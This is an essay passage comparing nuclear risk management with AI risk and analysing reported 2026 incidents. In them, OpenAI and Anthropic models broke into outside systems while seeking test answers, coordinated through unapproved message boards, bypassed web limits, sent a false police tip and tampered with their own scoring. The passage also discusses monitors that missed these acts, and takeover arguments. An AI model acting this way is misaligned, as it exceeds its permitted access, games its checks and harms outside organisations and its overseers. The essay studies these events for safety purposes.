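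They have better grounds for doubting that governments can separate the subject from politics. Wan's *Wither Nuclear Risk Reduction?* starts from a joint statement on preventing nuclear war that the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France issued on 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) concludes that preventing nuclear war depends more on politics than on the number or type of weapons.

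Defenders of deterrence worry, conversely, that some of these measures would make the weapons too safe. A threat to destroy a country that can destroy yours in return is hard to believe. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state lets a crisis become dangerous enough that war might start even if neither leader chooses it. Removing all of that danger would also remove the threat. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* adds that if the United States alone gave up its weapons, a nuclear war might do less damage, but a global war would probably become more likely.

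This is a good reason to examine each measure separately. Locks that work don't weaken deterrence much, because an enemy still has to expect an authorised launch. Making missiles slower to launch matters more, because an enemy that could destroy most of them on the ground might be tempted to try, although submarines at sea could still retaliate. The reply is strongest against one-sided disarmament and weakest against measures that prevent accidents, because accidents don't frighten an enemy into behaving better. But it also means that a government relying on Schelling's kind of threat has decided to keep some risk of a war nobody wants, and better engineering won't remove that risk.

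### How small a risk is small enough?

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trying, so they did the calculation and concluded that it would not. Arthur Compton, a project leader, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

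Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, was more interested in why anyone would think a risk of three in a million acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people in the world in 1945, that risk amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. He was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One group of physicists had called it safe because they put the chance of that over ten years below two in a hundred million. With six billion people then alive, a risk at that limit amounts to an expected loss of 120 lives. Kent thought nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The limit was an upper bound, though, and the true risk may well have been zero.

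To find a better standard, he looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing a risk until it was below one in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole human population gives

0.000001 × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^-15 a year

or one in a million billion. Kent argued that the acceptable risk should be far below even this, because people reasonably dislike one enormous loss more than many small ones. Counting future generations as well, he estimated that extinction could cost 10^17 lives, which lowers the limit to 10^-22. He admitted that this last step was controversial.

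Kent also discussed the objections that his argument leaves out the benefits of taking the risk and that, if applied everywhere, it might bring much of human life to a halt. Another common view is that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones we already face. The chance of an asteroid ten kilometres wide hitting the Earth is about one in a hundred million a year. Hellman's standard for nuclear war is of this kind, and it is ten million times looser than Kent's.

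*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) asks when we should take a risk seriously, a question that requires much less precision. Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was writing about AI, but his main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers were aiming for a one in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Someone could object that this principle lets people stop any activity by describing a sufficiently horrible outcome. Price replies that we have to rely on experts to filter out the wild claims, and that the objection is irrelevant when the estimated probabilities are far from tiny. Estimates for nuclear war are mostly between 0.01 percent and a few percent a year.

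A defender of deterrence can still say that nuclear weapons are worth the risk because they prevent other wars. We can roughly calculate how low the risk would have to be. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. Suppose that without nuclear weapons a war like that would happen every fifty years, and that deterrence prevents all of them. Deterrence would then save an average of 1.4 million lives a year. If an all-out nuclear war would kill five billion people, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved once the probability of such a war rose above about 0.03 percent a year.

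Both assumptions are disputable. A conventional war with modern weapons might be worse than the last one, or trade and exhaustion might have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Kent's preference for avoiding one enormous loss would push the limit lower. Yet even this fairly generous limit is too low to check against experience. The chance of getting through 81 years without an all-out war is 98 percent if the yearly risk is 0.03 percent, which is acceptable, and 78 percent if it is ten times higher, which is not. Our survival therefore favours the lower figure by only five to four.

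## Does the nuclear record carry over to artificial intelligence?

Premise 4 of the argument from survival is that humanity can manage other grave risks as it managed nuclear weapons. By late 2026 the risk most writers had in mind was artificial intelligence (AI). That summer two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Neither company reported that anyone had been hurt. Some commentators saw a chance to learn from incidents that did little harm, as reactor operators had. Others doubted that later incidents would do as little harm.

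### The nuclear analogy

Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are hostages of one another, as reactor operators were after Three Mile Island. If one company is reckless, its rivals may feel they have to follow, and all could lose credibility and face legal trouble. They therefore have a reason to police themselves without waiting for governments. But reactor operators were not racing each other, so none had to run its plant carelessly because a competitor did.

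The political scientist David Victor, who sits on the advisory board of the reactor operators' institute, makes a similar case in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He separates learning about new risks from punishing companies that break rules. The institute concentrated on learning, and he thinks it worked because the industry supplied inspectors who knew what to look for. AI companies may be unwilling to lend their best engineers or let rivals see their secrets. Self-regulation also tends to work only when companies fear that government will otherwise impose something worse, and Victor doubts that Washington can still make that threat credible.

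The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the voluntary accord of September 2026 between AI companies and the White House needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The history of Peach Bottom supports both, since years of peer pressure achieved little there until the regulator closed the plant.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* describes how the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology after the Second World War. Cooperation came only after a series of incidents and near misses, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. The article expresses doubt that regulation or cooperation would do much for AI safety, because neither prevented nuclear accidents. That standard is too strict, because serious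 precursors to reactor accidents became much rarer under regulation, although they never stopped.

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that a country can run reactors while agreeing not to enrich uranium, but no similar line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. AI models are also digital, which makes their spread much harder to prevent. These are good objections to copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they don't show that companies can't learn from their own failures, which doesn't require separating peaceful AI from harmful AI.

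### Would there be a second attempt?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argue that trial and error can't work for the most dangerous systems. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so they can't choose or check exactly what a system will end up pursuing.
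2. A superintelligent system, meaning one far better than people at nearly every mental task, could defeat any attempt to correct it or switch it off.
3. Developers can safely test their methods only on weaker systems, because a failure with a superintelligent one would kill everyone.
4. Methods that work on weaker systems will probably fail on a superintelligent one, which will have options the weaker ones lacked.

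If all four are true, the methods have to work on the first attempt that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs once it is in space. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, writes that we have been lucky with nuclear weapons but can't expect the same luck with AI we don't control. He wants governments to ban superintelligence.

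The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Developers may have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but they could still learn from earlier failures. Space engineers do learn from ground tests. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this and still say that the decisive faults will appear only once a system is powerful enough to exploit them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which concerns how far lessons from one system apply to the next.

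Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a single decisive moment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a model can do in a laboratory from its effects on the world, which depend on people building products with it and on organisations changing how they work. They expect these changes to take decades. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to reorganise production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Most mistakes would then happen while they are still survivable. They argue that governments should prepare to absorb and correct these mistakes, an approach they call resilience, as Wildavsky did.

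### What the companies found in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes some of the year's milder incidents. During tests and everyday use by staff, the company's Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

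In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam.

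The break-ins were more serious. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the models looked for the answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the incident involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

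There had been warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that on 12 May, copies of a model that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages. Later that month, one team noticed some of this activity, as well as unapproved internet access. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, but the tests resumed and the models rebuilt it within days. The information had not reached the people who needed it, much as the engineers' memos about the sticking valve had not reached Three Mile Island.

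Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, which staff found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August. The company and its testing contractor had left internet access open by mistake, so Daalder is wrong to say in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that these models broke out of a sealed environment.

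| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11–12 July, after signs from 12 May | 19 July | A security alert |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | A search of old records after OpenAI's announcement |
| An Anthropic model makes a fourth break-in | January | August | Staff gathering records for outside investigators |
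| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic's own investigation |

In November 1979 officers needed less than six minutes to rule that the attack on their screens was false. The AI companies took between a week and about seven months to recognise what had happened, mainly because nobody was watching these tests as they ran. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It later found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Any count of such incidents is therefore a minimum, like the counts of nuclear close calls.

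The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Slow adoption doesn't protect outsiders from a model that reaches them before anyone has adopted it. But the incident gives some support to their case for resilience, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, with help from its own AI models, before OpenAI got in touch.

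### What they changed

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also set clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can halt a test.

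Anthropic paused its hacking tests too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new program that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asked its outside testers to check before every test that the environment is isolated, to confirm that each task can be solved, and to tell the model what is off limits. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that after the October findings, the company cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

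These are real repairs, and the companies made them faster than most governments did after their close calls. But Anthropic's July search covered only hacking tests, and the October cases came from other tests and from staff using the models. The false police tip happened before the repairs, so it isn't evidence that they failed, but it does suggest that the company first looked for more problems of the kind it had just found. NORAD did the same when it made rules about test data and then had trouble with a chip.

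Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had explained away good evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. The July explanation pointed mainly to better network settings and monitoring, while the later one also requires changes to how the company trains its models. American officials who blamed a 46-cent chip in 1980 were slower to look for other causes.

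Outside investigators have had limited access to AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May, which are the most useful part of the story for preventing another incident. Anthropic has since given METR at least eight weeks and access to records from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents. Both inquiries needed the company's consent, whereas American air crash investigators have a legal duty to investigate.

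### What the law makes them report

The reporting rules in force in late 2026 mostly cover incidents that cause harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model.

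The remaining kind is a near miss. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done, so their break-ins probably fall outside the definition. OpenAI's case is harder to classify because its models used forbidden channels but may not have deceived anyone in the law's sense.

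The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An accompanying voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, companies report data on near misses only as background to a serious incident.

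A New York law with a 72-hour deadline is due to take effect in 2027. In the newest federal rule, announced on 9 October 2026, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reported the requirement alongside the Philadelphia police's complaint that a two-month delay was "unacceptable". The federal rule applies even if nobody is injured, but only if an incident affects someone outside the company.

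None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the messages its models exchanged in May. Reactor operators, by contrast, must report many events in which a safeguard fails and nothing else happens.

### Where AI is better placed to learn

Nobody can rerun October 1962 to find out how often Savitsky would have fired his torpedo, so historians can't obtain the probability of escalation. Anthropic can roughly estimate something similar for its models, because it keeps records of what they did and can restart a model from a chosen point to see what happens. In one of the four break-ins, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped. When researchers restarted it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck.

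Reruns can also help researchers find causes. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to another model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A clearer instruction might therefore prevent the Opus incident but not the Mythos one.

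AI researchers can also cause a failure on purpose, which reactor engineers can rarely do. Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks that the company knew could be cheated on. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several models Anthropic had released misbehaved to the same degree.

AI also offers far more to study than the nuclear record does. By September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million records. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own tests, and in September news emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked Australia's Medicare portal. The companies published their findings within weeks or months, while the Soviet Union hid Petrov's alarm for years. Anthropic found its break-ins only because a competitor had announced one, which is still better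 than the superpowers did with their false alarms.

### Where it is worse placed

AI systems change much faster than weapons do. An engineer who found a weak switch in a hydrogen bomb could expect the same switch to be in service for decades. Anthropic's four break-ins involved four different models in about six months, and by September the company was testing newer ones. It put off a full study of the January incident partly because that model was older and had gone through a significantly different mix of training.

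AI also differs from most other fields in that the system under study may adapt to safeguards, as rivals and criminals do. A model trained not to set off an alarm may learn to avoid the alarm without giving up the behaviour it was meant to detect. For this reason, Anthropic altered one of its monitors before using it in training. It also found that a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Like the Goldsboro bomb's safety devices, the barriers were not independent of one another.

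Private ownership of AI has mixed effects. Daalder asks why governments forbid companies to own nuclear weapons but leave AI almost entirely unregulated, even though the head of Anthropic says AI may come to resemble material for such weapons. Companies have commercial reasons to move quickly and disclose selectively. But state ownership of nuclear weapons made secrecy easier, and the Air Force protected its budget much as a company might. The number of owners may be a bigger problem. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and their developers may not have made the same repairs.

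These small failures resemble the large one that people fear in some respects. Models ignored limits to reach a goal, and OpenAI's models worked together without permission. But they were still trying to pass their tests, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that has lasting goals of its own and is capable enough to hide them. Such a system might produce fewer incidents than today's models, so a drop in incidents could mean that systems are safer or that they are hiding their goals.

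A simple formula separates the two things in dispute. Let R be the risk of a catastrophe if nobody learns anything, w the share of that risk that comes from failures with a survivable version beforehand, and f the share of those that people notice and fix in time. Then

remaining risk = R × (1 − w × f)

Suppose the initial risk, R, is 10 percent and developers fix three-quarters of what they are warned about (f = 0.75). If 80 percent of the danger gives a warning first (w = 0.8), the remaining risk is 4 percent. If only 20 percent does, the remaining risk is 8.5 percent, and even perfect repairs would only reduce it to 8 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that w is high, while Yudkowsky and Soares's implies that it is very low. The incidents of 2026, in which companies missed early signs and then made substantial repairs, are mostly evidence about f.

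Testing stronger models for the faults of weaker ones could give some evidence about w. Anthropic built a copy of the situation in which Mythos 5 had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real internet.
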